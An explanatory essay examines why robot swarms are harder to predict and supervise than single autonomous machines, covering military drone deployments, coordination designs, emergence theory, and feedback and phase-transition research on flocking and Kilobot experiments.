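# Why robot swarms are harder to predict and supervise than single autonomous systems

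## What a robot swarm is, and what it means to predict one

A robot swarm is a group of robots that adjust their behaviour to one another, mostly using local information, without step-by-step direction from a centre. The idea comes from animals such as starlings, which respond to the birds close to them and turn together as a flock without a leader. Armed forces want swarms to search ground, guard perimeters and overwhelm air defences. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty. Swarms added a difficulty to those talks that a single machine does not pose, because what a swarm does depends on how its robots affect one another as well as on the program inside each.

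A *unit* is one robot in a swarm. Its *local rule* determines its next action from what it senses or hears nearby, for example "if another unit comes within 20 metres, turn away from it". The swarm's *collective behaviour* is what it does as a whole, described without naming individual units. Ten units with the example rule will spread out over a field, although their code contains no instruction to spread out. Researchers call this effect *emergence*.

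Specialists disagree on how many robots make a swarm. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, reports that some put the minimum at two and others at forty. A team at Harvard University had run 1,000 by 2014. The study proposes a loose working definition, under which any robots that coordinate their actions towards a common goal are a swarm. That would include a group that one computer steers move by move. The narrower definition excludes such a group because its owner can read the plan off the computer.

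### Swarms, fleets, shows and massed attacks

A single autonomous machine may be hard to predict, but testing it alone covers the whole machine. A swarm adds interactions between units, which testing one unit can't reveal. In a fleet of separately controlled machines, by contrast, each machine has its own pilot or flight plan, and people coordinate any cooperation.

Drone light shows are often not swarms, although they look the most like them. Intel flew 1,218 drones for the 2018 Winter Olympics, and an external computer commanded all of them, according to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli. A massed attack is many weapons arriving together. In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book on military AI, Scharre says the elements of a true swarm must also change their behaviour in response to one another, and he judges that most mass drone attacks do not meet that condition.

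A rough way to tell a swarm from a scripted drone show is therefore to remove one unit mid-mission and watch the rest. The drones in a show fly on and leave a hole in the picture, while the units in a swarm close the gap, pick up the missing unit's task, or go wrong in some new way. The test is rough because show drones may also dodge one another, and an outsider who does not know the algorithms often cannot tell which kind of group is overhead.

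In September 2019, eighteen drones with bombs and seven cruise missiles got through Saudi Arabia's air defences, hit the Abqaiq and Khurais oil facilities and halved the country's output of crude oil and natural gas. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, calls the attackers a "swarm" in Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*. But he also writes that the drones did not communicate with one another to pick targets, and that each appears to have navigated by satellite to coordinates fixed before launch. If one had been shot down, the others would not have changed course to hit its target. If Sharkey's tentative account is right, this was a massed attack rather than a swarm. It was very hard to stop, but the people who launched it could easily predict it because they knew where each weapon was going.

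Units can also coordinate by watching each other, so the missing radio link would not have settled the question by itself. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, reprinted from The Economist of March 2026, describes the Russian V2U attack drone, whose wings come in different colours. For example, a red drone takes the most important target and an orange one takes the next, but if the orange drone detects that the red one has missed, it takes over the red drone's target. A drone that loses sight of its predecessor may act before its turn and cause its followers to do the same. These drones form a crude swarm, and testing a single V2U could not reveal this fault.

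### Four ways to coordinate many machines

Swarm designers choose how orders reach the units and, separately, how the units then divide up tasks. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli catalogue the options for both, which we can group into four arrangements based on what a person can see and direct.

Under central command, one controller receives the operator's order, works out a task for each unit and sends it. The controller can itself be a robot in the group. If the enemy destroys it, another robot can take over in a preset order, such as lowest surviving tail number first. Because the controller holds the whole plan, a person can inspect the plan and redirect a single unit. Whether the group still counts as a swarm depends on how much the controller leaves to the units, and a group is a fleet if the controller dictates every movement.

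In a hierarchy, the operator directs squad leaders, which pass instructions to the other robots. A broken link may therefore cut off one squad rather than the whole group. Orders take longer to arrive as the group grows, and the operator knows each squad's job but not necessarily what each robot in it is doing.

Units can instead reach agreement among themselves, by voting or by auction. In a simple auction, the operator posts a list of tasks. Each unit calculates a score for each task, such as the distance to the place plus a penalty for a low battery, and broadcasts it as a bid. The lowest bidder takes the task, and the bidding repeats until every task is assigned. A person controls the list and the bidding formula, but the allocation doesn't exist until the bidding settles. Because it can change whenever a unit drops out, the operator has little chance of knowing the next allocation, even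 while able to see the current one.

In a swarm that relies purely on local reaction, units do not bid. Each one senses its neighbours and applies its local rule, as fish do in a school. This works with little or no radio, which gives a jammer less to attack, but no computer holds a group plan that a person could read. The operator can see the units on a map if they report their positions, but can act only on the swarm as a whole, by broadcasting a new goal, changing the area or ending the mission, and only with a working link. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli write that predicting the behaviour of such a group becomes "incredibly difficult", even though engineers know what each unit can do.

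Their comparison of designs is a judgement based on research and interviews, not a measurement. They rate one leaderless design as more predictable than the others because the operator picks a ready-made behaviour, such as "search", from a finite library that every unit carries. This design copes badly with situations the library doesn't cover. Still, the absence of a leader does not by itself make a swarm unpredictable. Real systems are likely to mix methods. For example, units might vote on what they have seen while following a leader along the route.

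### Why build one

Although central command is the easiest to follow, the main reason for giving it up is that a group without a centre has no single point of failure. When a mine destroys one robot in a clearing team, the others continue the search. The units can also redistribute tasks to respond to surprises, and a swarm can mix kinds of unit, some with cameras and others with jammers or explosives.

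Swarms are also attractive because, at least in theory, the same algorithm can run in ten units or a hundred. They need fewer people, too. Controlling and maintaining even a small drone can take a crew of up to six, according to The Straits Times. A force that expects losses also wants cheap units. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme aims to cut the cost of an attack drone from $5,000 to about $3,000 and to field more than 200,000 by 2027, according to Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. This is a plan to buy drones in bulk, and nothing in the purchase makes them respond to one another.

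Many of these advantages also make a swarm harder for its operator to predict. A swarm that reassigns tasks after losing a robot is useful because nobody has to decide which robot takes over, but this also means nobody knows beforehand which one will. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a trade-off between resilience and predictability, and find no single architecture that performs best on every measure.

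### Three senses of prediction

Whether a swarm is unpredictable depends on what one wants to know about it. For example, ten drones might search a field one kilometre square (the numbers are invented). Each flies straight at 10 metres per second, turns away from any other drone within 20 metres, and turns back when it comes within 20 metres of the edge.

*Path prediction* means predicting what each unit will do and when, such as that drone 7 will be over the barn at minute twelve. This is almost impossible here. If a gust pushes drone 7 two metres to the left, so that it passes 19 metres from drone 4 instead of 21, both drones turn away, which changes or prevents later meetings.

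*Statistical prediction* means estimating how often the swarm will reach each kind of outcome. An engineer can simulate the search 1,000 times with varying winds. If the drones cover nine-tenths of the field within fifteen minutes in 960 of those runs, the estimated chance of doing so is 96 per cent, with a sampling error of a little over one percentage point either way. This estimate applies only to the simulated winds and field, so predictions for other conditions need separate evidence.

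A *bound* is a guarantee that the swarm will never do a stated thing, here leave the field. Suppose that the turn at the edge overrides every other rule and that a drone can turn in a circle of 15 metres' radius. A drone heading straight at the boundary starts its turn 20 metres out and travels at most 15 metres further towards it, which leaves 5 metres to spare, enough for half a second's delay. This guarantee doesn't depend on the other nine drones or on which drones met earlier. It requires only that the drone knows its position and that the wind doesn't push it beyond the margin, so a jammer that falsifies satellite signals can break it. The bound rules out only leaving the field. Two drones turning at the edge may still collide, because the edge rule overrides the rule that keeps them apart.

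When the US Air Force tested Perdix, a group of 103 very small drones released from an aircraft, planners asked for a flight plan for each drone. No such plan could exist because the drones determined their own paths in the air. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, the planners had to shift their thinking to "you need a box".

*Reliability*, a statistical prediction of success, is the probability that a system does its intended job for a stated time under stated conditions. A success rate of ninety-six per cent comes closer to a reliability figure when it includes those limits, such as "within fifteen minutes, in light wind". *Supervision* is a person's ability to see what the system is doing, judge it, and change or stop it in time. An operator with a perfect map still cannot supervise if the radio link is dead or the stop command arrives after the strike. Prediction and supervision are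 each possible without the other. A person may be able to halt a swarm whose paths nobody can predict, while the owner of a salvo of missiles with fixed coordinates may know every path but be unable to recall any of them.

### What is in use in late 2026

Most groups of drones that a single operator has controlled in combat have been small. Scharre dates the first alleged use of a true swarm to an Israeli attack in Gaza in 2021, but how those drones communicated is still unclear. In Ukraine, the company Swarmer had its first reported success in September 2025, according to The Straits Times, with one operator controlling a scout and two bombers. The operator used the scout to find the target, and the bombers engaged it automatically. The company says it has tested up to 25 drones. In *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*, a May 2026 AFP report in The Standard, Swarmer's US chief executive dates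 the first combat use of its early swarm technology to April 2024 and says that people still choose the targets. The head of Ukraine's Defense AI Center told AFP that swarms were "in the testing phase".

Many of the systems that let one Ukrainian operator run several drones involve less coordination than that. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports a raid by five bombers under one pilot. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a cargo system that calculates routes for a whole group so that the drones do not collide. The operator switches between them and flies by hand in the final minutes. By the definition above, this is a fleet controlled from one screen rather than a swarm. It is still useful. The ministry says that deliveries in one battalion doubled within a month.

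American groups are of similar size, and the public evidence comes from test ranges. In January, Kiến Thức's *Auterion thử nghiệm bầy đàn drone Skynode tấn công đa mục tiêu* described a live-fire test in Florida in which one operator sent three drones against three targets while Auterion's software handled navigation, formation and collision avoidance. In Maryland, according to RTVI's *Bloomberg* digest of August, an operator gave each of five quadcopters its own part of a tank to hit, so a person had divided the work before launch. Auterion's chief executive claims that with the company's software, if one drone is lost, another takes over its target. The Pentagon also wants one operator to direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles across several domains, and Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported progress on 19 November.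 ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that the department will publish results only when the competition behind the software ends.

The large numbers come from Chinese state television. In January it claimed that one person can control more than 200 fixed-wing drones that coordinate by "autonomous negotiation" (NDTV, *Chinese Army Showcases 200-Drone Swarm Controlled By Single Operator*). In March it showed Atlas, a system whose command vehicle can reportedly manage up to 96 drones, though SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* cautions that nobody has independently verified its abilities. The state manufacturer CETC, however, considers only swarms of identical drones mature, and says that mixed swarms in contested conditions and tactics against a live opponent still need work (Liang, 2026, *Drone swarm tech valued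 by both defense and civilian sectors*). The shortcomings are the more credible part of this assessment, because CETC has an obvious interest in claiming maturity and much less reason to invent problems.

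## Emergence, and why it is not the same as unpredictability

People who doubt that anyone can predict what a swarm will do usually cite emergence. The standard example is an animated flock of birds whose whole program fits in three lines.

### Three rules that make a flock

Scripting the path of every bird in an animated flock is tedious, and it's hard to keep the birds from flying through one another. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, got rid of the scripts. He gave each simulated bird, or "boid", the same three rules:

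1. Avoid collisions with nearby boids.
2. Match the speed and heading of nearby boids.
3. Stay close to nearby boids.

A boid has a limit on how much it can accelerate at any moment. It first uses as much of that acceleration as it needs to avoid collisions, then divides whatever is left among its other rules.

None of the rules refers to the flock as a whole. Even the one Reynolds called "flock centering" only makes a boid steer towards the average position of its neighbours. In the middle of the group, a boid has neighbours on all sides, so the pull nearly cancels out. At the edge, its neighbours are all on one side, so it turns inward. This holds the flock together even though no boid calculates where the edge is. In an earlier version, every boid steered towards the centre of the entire flock, and widely scattered boids all rushed to the same point at once. Realistic flocking appeared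 only after Reynolds limited the boids to local information. The flock could then also split around an obstacle, because a boid whose neighbours go left will follow them even if the rest go right.

Reynolds writes that he enjoyed not knowing what his flocks would do, until he had deadlines and needed the flocks to do something in particular. Yet his program uses random numbers only to pick the starting positions, and everything afterwards follows from the rules. If the program replays the same random numbers, a flock that surprised its programmer the first time will repeat every turn.

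### Weak and strong emergence

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives the most useful definition for our purposes. A state of a whole system is *weakly emergent* if one can derive it from the rule that governs the parts and from the external conditions, but only by simulation. For a swarm, the external conditions are the units' starting positions and every later outside influence, such as gusts and jamming. To simulate the swarm, one applies the rule to every unit, works out where they all are a moment later, and repeats.

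One can calculate the future state of many systems without working through the steps in between. If a train travels at a constant speed, multiplying speed by time gives its position in ten hours as easily as in ten minutes. A weakly emergent state has no such formula, so the work grows with how far ahead one wants to predict. Bedau means this as a fact about the system rather than about human limitations. Even a perfect calculator would have to work through every step, though it would do so faster than we do.

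His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. One pattern of five living cells, the glider, reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. On an otherwise empty grid, anyone can therefore say where it will be after four million steps. Another pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, grows irregularly and throws off gliders as it goes. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows forever is to run it. (It doesn't. It settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells.)

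The two patterns have the same number of cells and obey the same rule, but only the R pentomino's fate is weakly emergent. So weak emergence is a property of particular outcomes, not of a system as a whole. The time the ten search drones from the previous section need to cover nine-tenths of the field is plausibly weakly emergent, because it depends on a long series of encounters. But we could show that they stay inside the field using only a turning circle and a margin, without a simulation, so that outcome is not weakly emergent.

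Units that turn away from their neighbours will spread out over a field. This behaviour is emergent in the sense introduced earlier, but it is easy to foresee. Other writers use the word more loosely. The philosophical essay *Varieties of Emergence* calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when it is "unexpected" given the principles that govern the parts. On that definition, a phenomenon can stop being emergent as people gain experience and come to expect it.

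*Strong emergence* is a much bolder claim. In the version Bedau criticises, the whole has a power over its parts that does not come from the parts' activity. Several older accounts add that nobody could predict an emergent property even from complete information about the parts. Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and sees little sign that science needs it. Swarm robotics doesn't seem to need it either. The computer works out each frame of Reynolds's animation from the individual boids, with no separate contribution from the flock. Anyone who says that a swarm literally has a mind of its own is claiming something like strong emergence, and would need evidence that no flocking model provides.

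*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the objection that Bedau's definition describes only a limit on what we can know, and nothing about the world. This matters little to operators, because their worry is that they can't work out beforehand what a swarm will do.

### Randomness, chaos and malfunction

Emergence doesn't require randomness. The Game of Life produces emergent patterns from rules that involve no chance. Behavior can also be random without being emergent, as when a single robot tosses a coin at every junction and has no other robots to interact with.

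*Chaos* is also different from emergence. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially, as when a gust moves one search drone by two metres and changes all its later meetings with other drones. A single machine, such as a pendulum with a joint in the middle, can be chaotic. Bedau treats chaos as one source of weak emergence, but he thinks complex systems generally need simulation whether or not they are chaotic.

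A malfunction occurs when a unit fails to follow its rule, but an emergent failure can happen while every unit follows its rule, as when two groups of robots meet in a doorway and each waits for the other to move. The engineer then has to change the rule, because no robot is broken. Malfunctions and emergent failures often occur together. When one of the Russian V2U drones loses sight of its predecessor and attacks too early, that drone has malfunctioned, but the drones that copy it are working as designed.

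An engineer with a good simulation can usually separate these causes. If the outcome changes when only the random numbers change, chance plays a part. If moving one unit by a centimetre completely changes how the mission unfolds, the swarm is sensitive to small differences in its starting conditions, as chaotic systems are. If the logs show that every unit obeyed its rule, the problem comes from how the units interact.

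### The argument from emergence to unpredictability

The usual argument runs as follows:

1. The behaviour of a swarm is emergent.
2. One can learn emergent behaviour only by running the system.
3. Therefore nobody can know what a swarm will do before using it.

Military writing comes close to this. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) quotes two examples. In a 2016 report, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote that "today" it would be difficult to know in advance whether a swarm's adaptive responses would help or harm a mission. In a 2017 report, Andrew Ilachinski of the Center for Naval Analyses found an "irreducible uncertainty" in how any change, however small, will affect the swarm's overall behaviour. Better methods might reduce the difficulty the board describes, but Ilachinski's wording rules that out for the uncertainty he describes.

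Swarm behaviour is emergent in the sense that no unit's rule contains it, but this does not mean that predicting it requires running the system. When units spread out across a field, for example, their behaviour is emergent in this sense but can be predicted without running the system. The argument works only if "emergent" is used in Bedau's sense, in which the behaviour can be derived only by running the system, and only some swarm behaviour is emergent in that sense. The argument sounds convincing partly because "emergent" changes its meaning between the first line and the second.

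The claim that one must run the system is also ambiguous, because it could mean running the swarm itself or a simulation of it. Bedau's definition requires a simulation, which can be run before launch. He concludes that weakly emergent states *are* predictable in principle, because given the rule and all the external conditions, we can run the simulation for as long as necessary and see what happens. Some philosophers reply that watching events unfold step by step hardly counts as prediction. I think a commander would count it as prediction if the simulation finished before the mission started.

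The argument regains some force because prediction requires knowing "all the external conditions." Bedau concedes that for an open system, meaning one that outside events can disturb, we would have to know every disturbance in advance, so its emergent states are predictable *only* in principle. Reynolds found that his flocks became "rather sterile" when left alone, and that their most interesting motion came from meeting other objects. A swarm in combat is about as open as a system can be, and even a perfect simulation of its units would not include the wind on the day or the enemy's jammer.

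But people seldom need every detail. Bedau points out that if we run the Game of Life from many random starting patterns and count how often a glider soon appears, we can measure the probability quite accurately, though we still can't tell which patterns will produce one without running them. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, by Israeli and Goldenfeld, studies simpler, one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life. Some of these are *computationally irreducible*, which means that no calculation gets to the answer faster than running the system does. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced the detailed systems with coarser ones that reproduce the large-scale pattern and ignore the small-scale details. They found that an irreducible system can be predictable at the coarser level, and that sometimes there is even a shortcut at that level, although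 there is none for the details. This doesn't show that every robot swarm has a helpful coarse description.

Patterns in the Game of Life can carry out any computation, so no single method can decide, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. This result concerns all possible patterns over unlimited time, so it does not show that a particular swarm is unpredictable. An engineer has to answer questions about one design whose batteries last, say, forty minutes. A proof may well exist for that design, and without one the engineer can still simulate whole missions.

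The remaining argument is that nobody can know a swarm's exact course without knowing the details of its surroundings. That limit is serious, but much narrower than the original conclusion.

### Emergence by design

A more direct objection to equating emergence with unpredictability is that engineers produce emergent behaviour on purpose. According to *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025), researchers who work with simulated swarms tend to discover collective behaviours by experimenting with the rules, while engineers choose the behaviour they want and then design local rules to produce it. If the engineers succeed, the swarm behaves as expected even though no single unit's rules specify the collective behaviour. They can repeat it, and for some designs they can prove beforehand that it will occur.

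In 2014 Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal of Harvard University tested this with 1,024 small robots called Kilobots. A Kilobot uses vibrating motors to slide across a table and can't travel far in a straight line precisely. It exchanges infrared messages with robots within 10 centimetres, about three times its diameter, and can estimate their distance but not their direction.

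All the robots received the same program and a picture of the shape they should form. The researchers packed them together and placed four specially programmed "seed" robots beside the group to mark where the shape should begin. Robots on the outside of the group crept along its edge until they reached the seeds. A moving robot worked out its position from its distances to at least three robots that already knew theirs, and compared that position with the picture. Once inside the shape, it kept following the edge and stopped when it was about to leave the shape or came up against a stopped robot in the same layer, so the shape grew outward in layers.

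Before the experiment, the team had proved that the algorithm would correctly complete any connected shape without holes, subject to some restrictions. The proof covered idealised robots, but in the real ones motors failed, and robots pushed each other out of position. The researchers observed that such rare errors were inevitable over tens of hours and could bring the abstract algorithm to a complete halt. They therefore added rules by which robots check on their neighbours. For example, if a robot should be moving but its distance to its neighbours doesn't change, it is probably stuck, so it can restart its motors or signal to the others to go around it.

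The full swarm formed two shapes in about twelve hours each, and the team ran eleven more trials with smaller groups. Every trial finished without human help, though some shapes were slightly warped or had gaps in the packing. When about 100 robots formed the same rectangle ten times, the accuracy was similar each time, but the robots often packed together differently.

The experiment also produced collective behaviour nobody had designed. Traffic jams formed behind slow robots, and moving robots knocked into the waiting group and left its edge jagged, which led to more collisions. The researchers write that idealised mathematical models don't predict these effects. In the Wyss Institute's *A self organizing thousand robot swarm*, Harvard's own account of the work, Nagpal says that simulation "can only go so far" because real physical interactions make a difference.

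This is good evidence that emergence and reliable results can go together, but it comes from a flat table with no wind and no enemy. Two successes at full size are also weak evidence of reliability, since a design that failed half the time would still succeed twice in a row one time in four. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* itself says that swarms designed in this way can generally work only in controlled environments, and that behaviours discovered in simulation are extremely difficult to transfer to real robots. The more recent *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) addresses changing conditions. It argues that real tasks rarely call for one fixed pattern, and looks for a single model that can regulate a swarm as it moves from one collective behaviour to another.

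### Which predictions survive

Emergence hinders path prediction most. Nobody could have said beforehand which Kilobot would end up at which point of the shape. Working that out would have required simulating the run step by step, and the simulation would have needed the exact quirks of every robot's two motors.

We can still largely predict a swarm's behaviour statistically, because we can count how often something happens without being able to derive it. But these predictions can be wrong if the simulation behind them leaves out an interaction that matters in reality. If the simulated robots never collide, a thousand runs will give a precise estimate that doesn't account for collisions. A small change in conditions can also push a swarm from one collective behaviour into another, so a frequency measured on one side of that threshold may be useless on the other.

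Bounds are most reliable when they follow from each unit's own rule, as with the drones that turn back at the edge of the field. Some bounds are themselves emergent. The R pentomino stops growing, for example, but people learned this only by running the pattern. Likewise, whether the number of drones over the barn ever exceeds five may depend on thousands of encounters, unless the designer adds a rule that enforces that limit.

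### Wanting both emergence and control

Armed forces both want emergence and worry about it. Hälterlein, who works at Paderborn University, examines this ambivalence in an article in a Cambridge University Press journal. He read public documents, mostly American, and ran no experiments, so his study is better evidence of what planners hope and fear than of how swarms behave.

He finds both attitudes, sometimes in the same writers. After the Perdix test, the Pentagon office behind it praised the drones' ability to rearrange themselves when one dropped out. John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt promoted swarming as a military doctrine in a RAND study of 2000, but they doubted that real military swarms should be fully autonomous and wanted someone to keep an overall view, which they called "topsight".

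The planners usually respond with indirect control, in which the commander gives the swarm a mission and engineers shape its behaviour by adjusting the local rules. One American research programme, OFFSET, aimed to let small infantry units direct up to 250 robots with a playbook of tactics built from simple behaviours. Hälterlein describes the task as steering between governing too little and too much. Too little control leaves harmful behaviour unchecked, while too much makes the swarm less adaptable and may even cause the behaviour that the commander wanted to prevent.

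His central argument is that a swarm modelled on living swarms inherits their risks along with their strengths. He adds that neither advance programming nor a person who can abort the mission can *eliminate* the risk of unintended attacks. That is surely right, but it is also true of a single autonomous weapon. How much risk remains, and whether it is greater in a swarm, has to be measured and can't be determined from the documents he studied.

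Whether emergence and control conflict depends on what the commander wants to control. Approving every unit's path removes most of the benefit of using a swarm, while requiring only that the swarm stay inside a set area removes much less, because the units can still divide the work within it. The swarm can't follow a target that drives out of the area, but the commander knows about that limitation beforehand.

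The conflict is real when the commander needs to control the adaptation itself. If units may choose new targets as the situation changes, the swarm is useful because it makes choices that nobody made in advance. A commander with a forecast that the swarm will choose well 96 per cent of the time still does not know what it will hit today. The commander can fix the targets before launch and leave only the routes and timing to the units, but then the swarm will not attack a more important target that appears ten minutes later.

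## How feedback, thresholds and crowding change what a swarm does

A robot working alone reacts to walls, wind and its own battery, but the walls and wind don't react to it. In a swarm, much of what a unit reacts to is other units, which are also reacting to it. This produces *interaction effects*, which are changes in the outcome caused by units affecting one another. These effects disappear when an engineer tests each unit alone. Some amplify small disturbances, and others make a whole group change its behaviour abruptly even though nobody has changed its program.

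### How copying settles a choice

*Positive feedback* means that a change produces more of the same change. A swarm has it whenever units copy one another. Designers often want it because it lets a leaderless group agree on one route or landing site.

Cockroaches follow a rule of this type that is simple enough to work through by hand. Young German cockroaches with a choice of two identical shelters mostly gather under one of them within 24 hours. According to *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates*, a single rule can account for this: the more cockroaches there are under a shelter, the less likely each of them is to leave. In the model, a cockroach's chance of leaving in one time step is

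0.06 ÷ (6 + X²)

where X is the number of cockroaches under that shelter.

Suppose twenty robots use this rule at two identical charging stations, and a robot that leaves one station drives straight to the other. The table shows how fast robots leave each station when they are split between the two in different ways.

| Robots at the two stations | Departures from the fuller station per 1,000 steps | Departures from the emptier station per 1,000 steps |
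|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 12 and 8 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| 15 and 5 | 3.9 | 9.7 |
| 19 and 1 | 3.1 | 8.6 |

With ten robots at each station, robots move in both directions at the same rate. But eventually, by chance, a couple more robots will go one way than the other. At 12 and 8, the emptier station loses robots faster than the fuller one, so the gap tends to grow until almost all the robots are at one station. Because the stations are identical, each ends up with the majority half the time.

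Testing a single robot would not reveal this, because a lone robot following this rule divides its time equally between the stations. A test with four robots would also mislead. When they are split 3 and 1, the fuller station loses 12 robots per 1,000 steps and the emptier one loses 8.6, so the group tends to return to two at each station. Groups switch from sharing to crowding at about five robots, although every robot runs the same program regardless of group size.

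Biologists know this kind of switch well. *Symmetry Restoring Bifurcation in Collective Decision-Making* (Zabzina, Dussutour and colleagues, 2014) models a further switch, in which very large groups go back to using both options evenly because a second, negative feedback regulates the flow towards each feeding site. The model is consistent with the behaviour of three strains of slime mould. If a robot swarm had both kinds of feedback, a test with a medium-sized group would be a poor guide to how smaller and larger groups behave.

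*Stabilizing Role of Uninformed Participants in Collective Decision Making* (2026) reanalyses older experiments in which 100 Kilobots, the small vibrating robots that formed shapes in the Harvard experiment, chose between two identical sites. It measures one site's lead over the other as a share of all the robots that have chosen, so 0 means a tie and 1 means unanimity. Differences in this lead between runs grew at first, peaked partway through and then collapsed as the swarm reached a clear decision. The paper interprets this as a long period in which the swarm is very sensitive to small influences. This means an operator's nudge towards one site would have the most effect before the decision forms.

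Once a group has settled on an option, it can have difficulty switching to a better one. *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants* describes a classic experiment in which colonies of black garden ants had settled on a poor feeder and could not switch when a better one appeared, because the trail to the old feeder was already so strong that it kept recruiting ants. A robot swarm that relies on copying could persist with a bad landing site for the same reason, even if every unit follows its rule.

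Positive feedback makes it hard to predict which option will win, but the statistics of the choice can still be predictable. In *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (2025), researchers started 50 Kilobots with 25 in favour of each option and stopped a trial once 70 per cent had agreed for a minute, or after twenty minutes. The results of 24 trials agreed well, though only qualitatively, with a mathematical model and simulations. Three repetitions per condition were too few to reveal a rare outcome. *Honeybee-like collective decision making in a kilobot swarm* (2023) reports a closer match, with the long-run averages of real Kilobots close to the simulated ones.

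### The threshold between disorder and common motion

Reynolds's boids needed three rules to make a flock. In 1995 Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, kept only a version of the second, matching the neighbours' heading, and added random errors. Their particles all move at the same speed in a square whose opposite edges join up, so that a particle leaving on the right comes back on the left. At every step, each particle updates its heading θ as follows:

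θ(t + 1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ + Δθ

The term ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ is the average heading of all particles within a distance r of a given particle, including the particle itself. Δθ is the noise, a random angle between −η/2 and +η/2, with every angle equally likely. If η is zero, each particle adopts the average heading exactly. If η is 2π, a full circle, each particle's direction is completely random.

To measure how well the group moves together, the researchers add up the velocities of all N particles as arrows, take the length of the result, and divide by what the length would be if all the arrows pointed the same way:

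vₐ = |**v**₁ + **v**₂ + … + **v**ₙ| ÷ (N × v)

Here v is the common speed. This *order parameter* is 1 when all particles share a heading and close to 0 when their headings cancel out. Two particles flying north and two flying east give 0.71.

With 300 particles in a square 7 units wide (r is one unit) and η at 2.0, which allows errors of up to 57 degrees either way, the particles moved randomly with only some correlation between neighbours. With the same number in a square 5 units wide and errors of at most 3 degrees, all of them ended up moving in one direction, which no rule had specified. Low noise alone was not enough to produce this, because in a square 25 units wide the particles were so sparse that they formed separate groups, each with its own direction.

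The team found a threshold both when they changed only the noise and when they changed only the density. Just below the critical noise η_c, the order parameter grew roughly in proportion to (η_c − η)^0.45. An exponent below one half makes the curve very steep at the start, so noise 1 per cent below the threshold produces more than a third as much order as noise 10 per cent below it. Physicists call such a change a *phase transition*, by analogy with freezing water.

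A lone particle has no such threshold. It has only its own heading to average, so more noise just makes its path more crooked. An engineer who measured its path at two noise levels could reasonably estimate what happens in between, but the same estimate for the group could be badly wrong if the threshold lay between the two measurements.

Ten real drones crossed a threshold like this near Bordeaux in April 2025, in gusts of up to 33 kilometres per hour. In *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025) gave each drone a rule with two adjustable strengths, one for attraction to its two most influential neighbours and one for alignment with them. When alignment was weak, the drones stayed together but pointed in different directions, and when it was strong they headed the same way, like a school of fish.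 The team raised the alignment strength by 0.025 every minute and recorded the value at which the drones' behaviour changed.

In between, the group's alignment fluctuated most. When an eleventh drone flew straight at the swarm in this range, the drones turned sharply and lost their alignment, then recovered it in five or six seconds. This sensitivity could help a swarm dodge an attacker, but the researchers warn that it also makes the swarm more vulnerable to measurement errors and changes in its surroundings.

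The simulation had put the sensitive range at alignment strengths of 0.05 to 0.075, but in the field it ran from about 0.1 to 0.2. A designer who relied on the simulation and chose 0.1 would have expected a steady school and got a swarm at the edge of its least stable range. The researchers attribute the shift mostly to their simplified model of how a drone flies. If they are right, which is plausible, a small error about the individual drone moved the threshold of the whole group.

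Turning the setting back did not immediately undo the change either. The drones took about 5 seconds to line up after the alignment strength jumped, and about 15 seconds to lose alignment after it dropped. The results come from two days of flying, with each scenario repeated at least twice. Commands reached the drones through a drone-show company's ground station, so the flights tested the interaction rule but not coordination over the drones' own radios.

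### Why twenty units may not show what 2,000 will do

Vicsek and colleagues concluded that order sets in steeply but continuously. In 2004 Grégoire and Chaté, in *Onset of collective and cohesive motion*, simulated the same rule with much larger groups and found that order sets in abruptly. Near the threshold, the large group was either ordered or disordered, and rarely in between. The switch also showed *hysteresis*, meaning that order breaks down at one noise level and returns at another. They concluded that the change looked smooth in the earlier simulations because the groups were too small.

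In a small swarm, an abrupt change from disorder to order can look gradual. Random headings rarely cancel out exactly, so even in complete disorder the order parameter averages about 0.2 for 20 units, compared with 0.02 for 2,000. With 20 units it also varies widely from moment to moment, so in a test a disordered swarm will sometimes look fairly well aligned and an ordered one ragged. As a result, the average over many runs can rise gradually where a large group would switch abruptly.

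The group size at which the jump appears depends on the details of the model. Chaté's later paper, *Collective motion of self-propelled particles interacting without cohesion* (2007), puts the limit for Vicsek's original rule at a square about 128 units wide with two particles per unit of area, or roughly 33,000 particles. By this measure, a group of 2,000 is still small. *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009), however, reports that for slow particles the change remains continuous even with 131,044 of them. The two findings are compatible if slow groups must be even larger before they jump, but no finite simulation can settle that.

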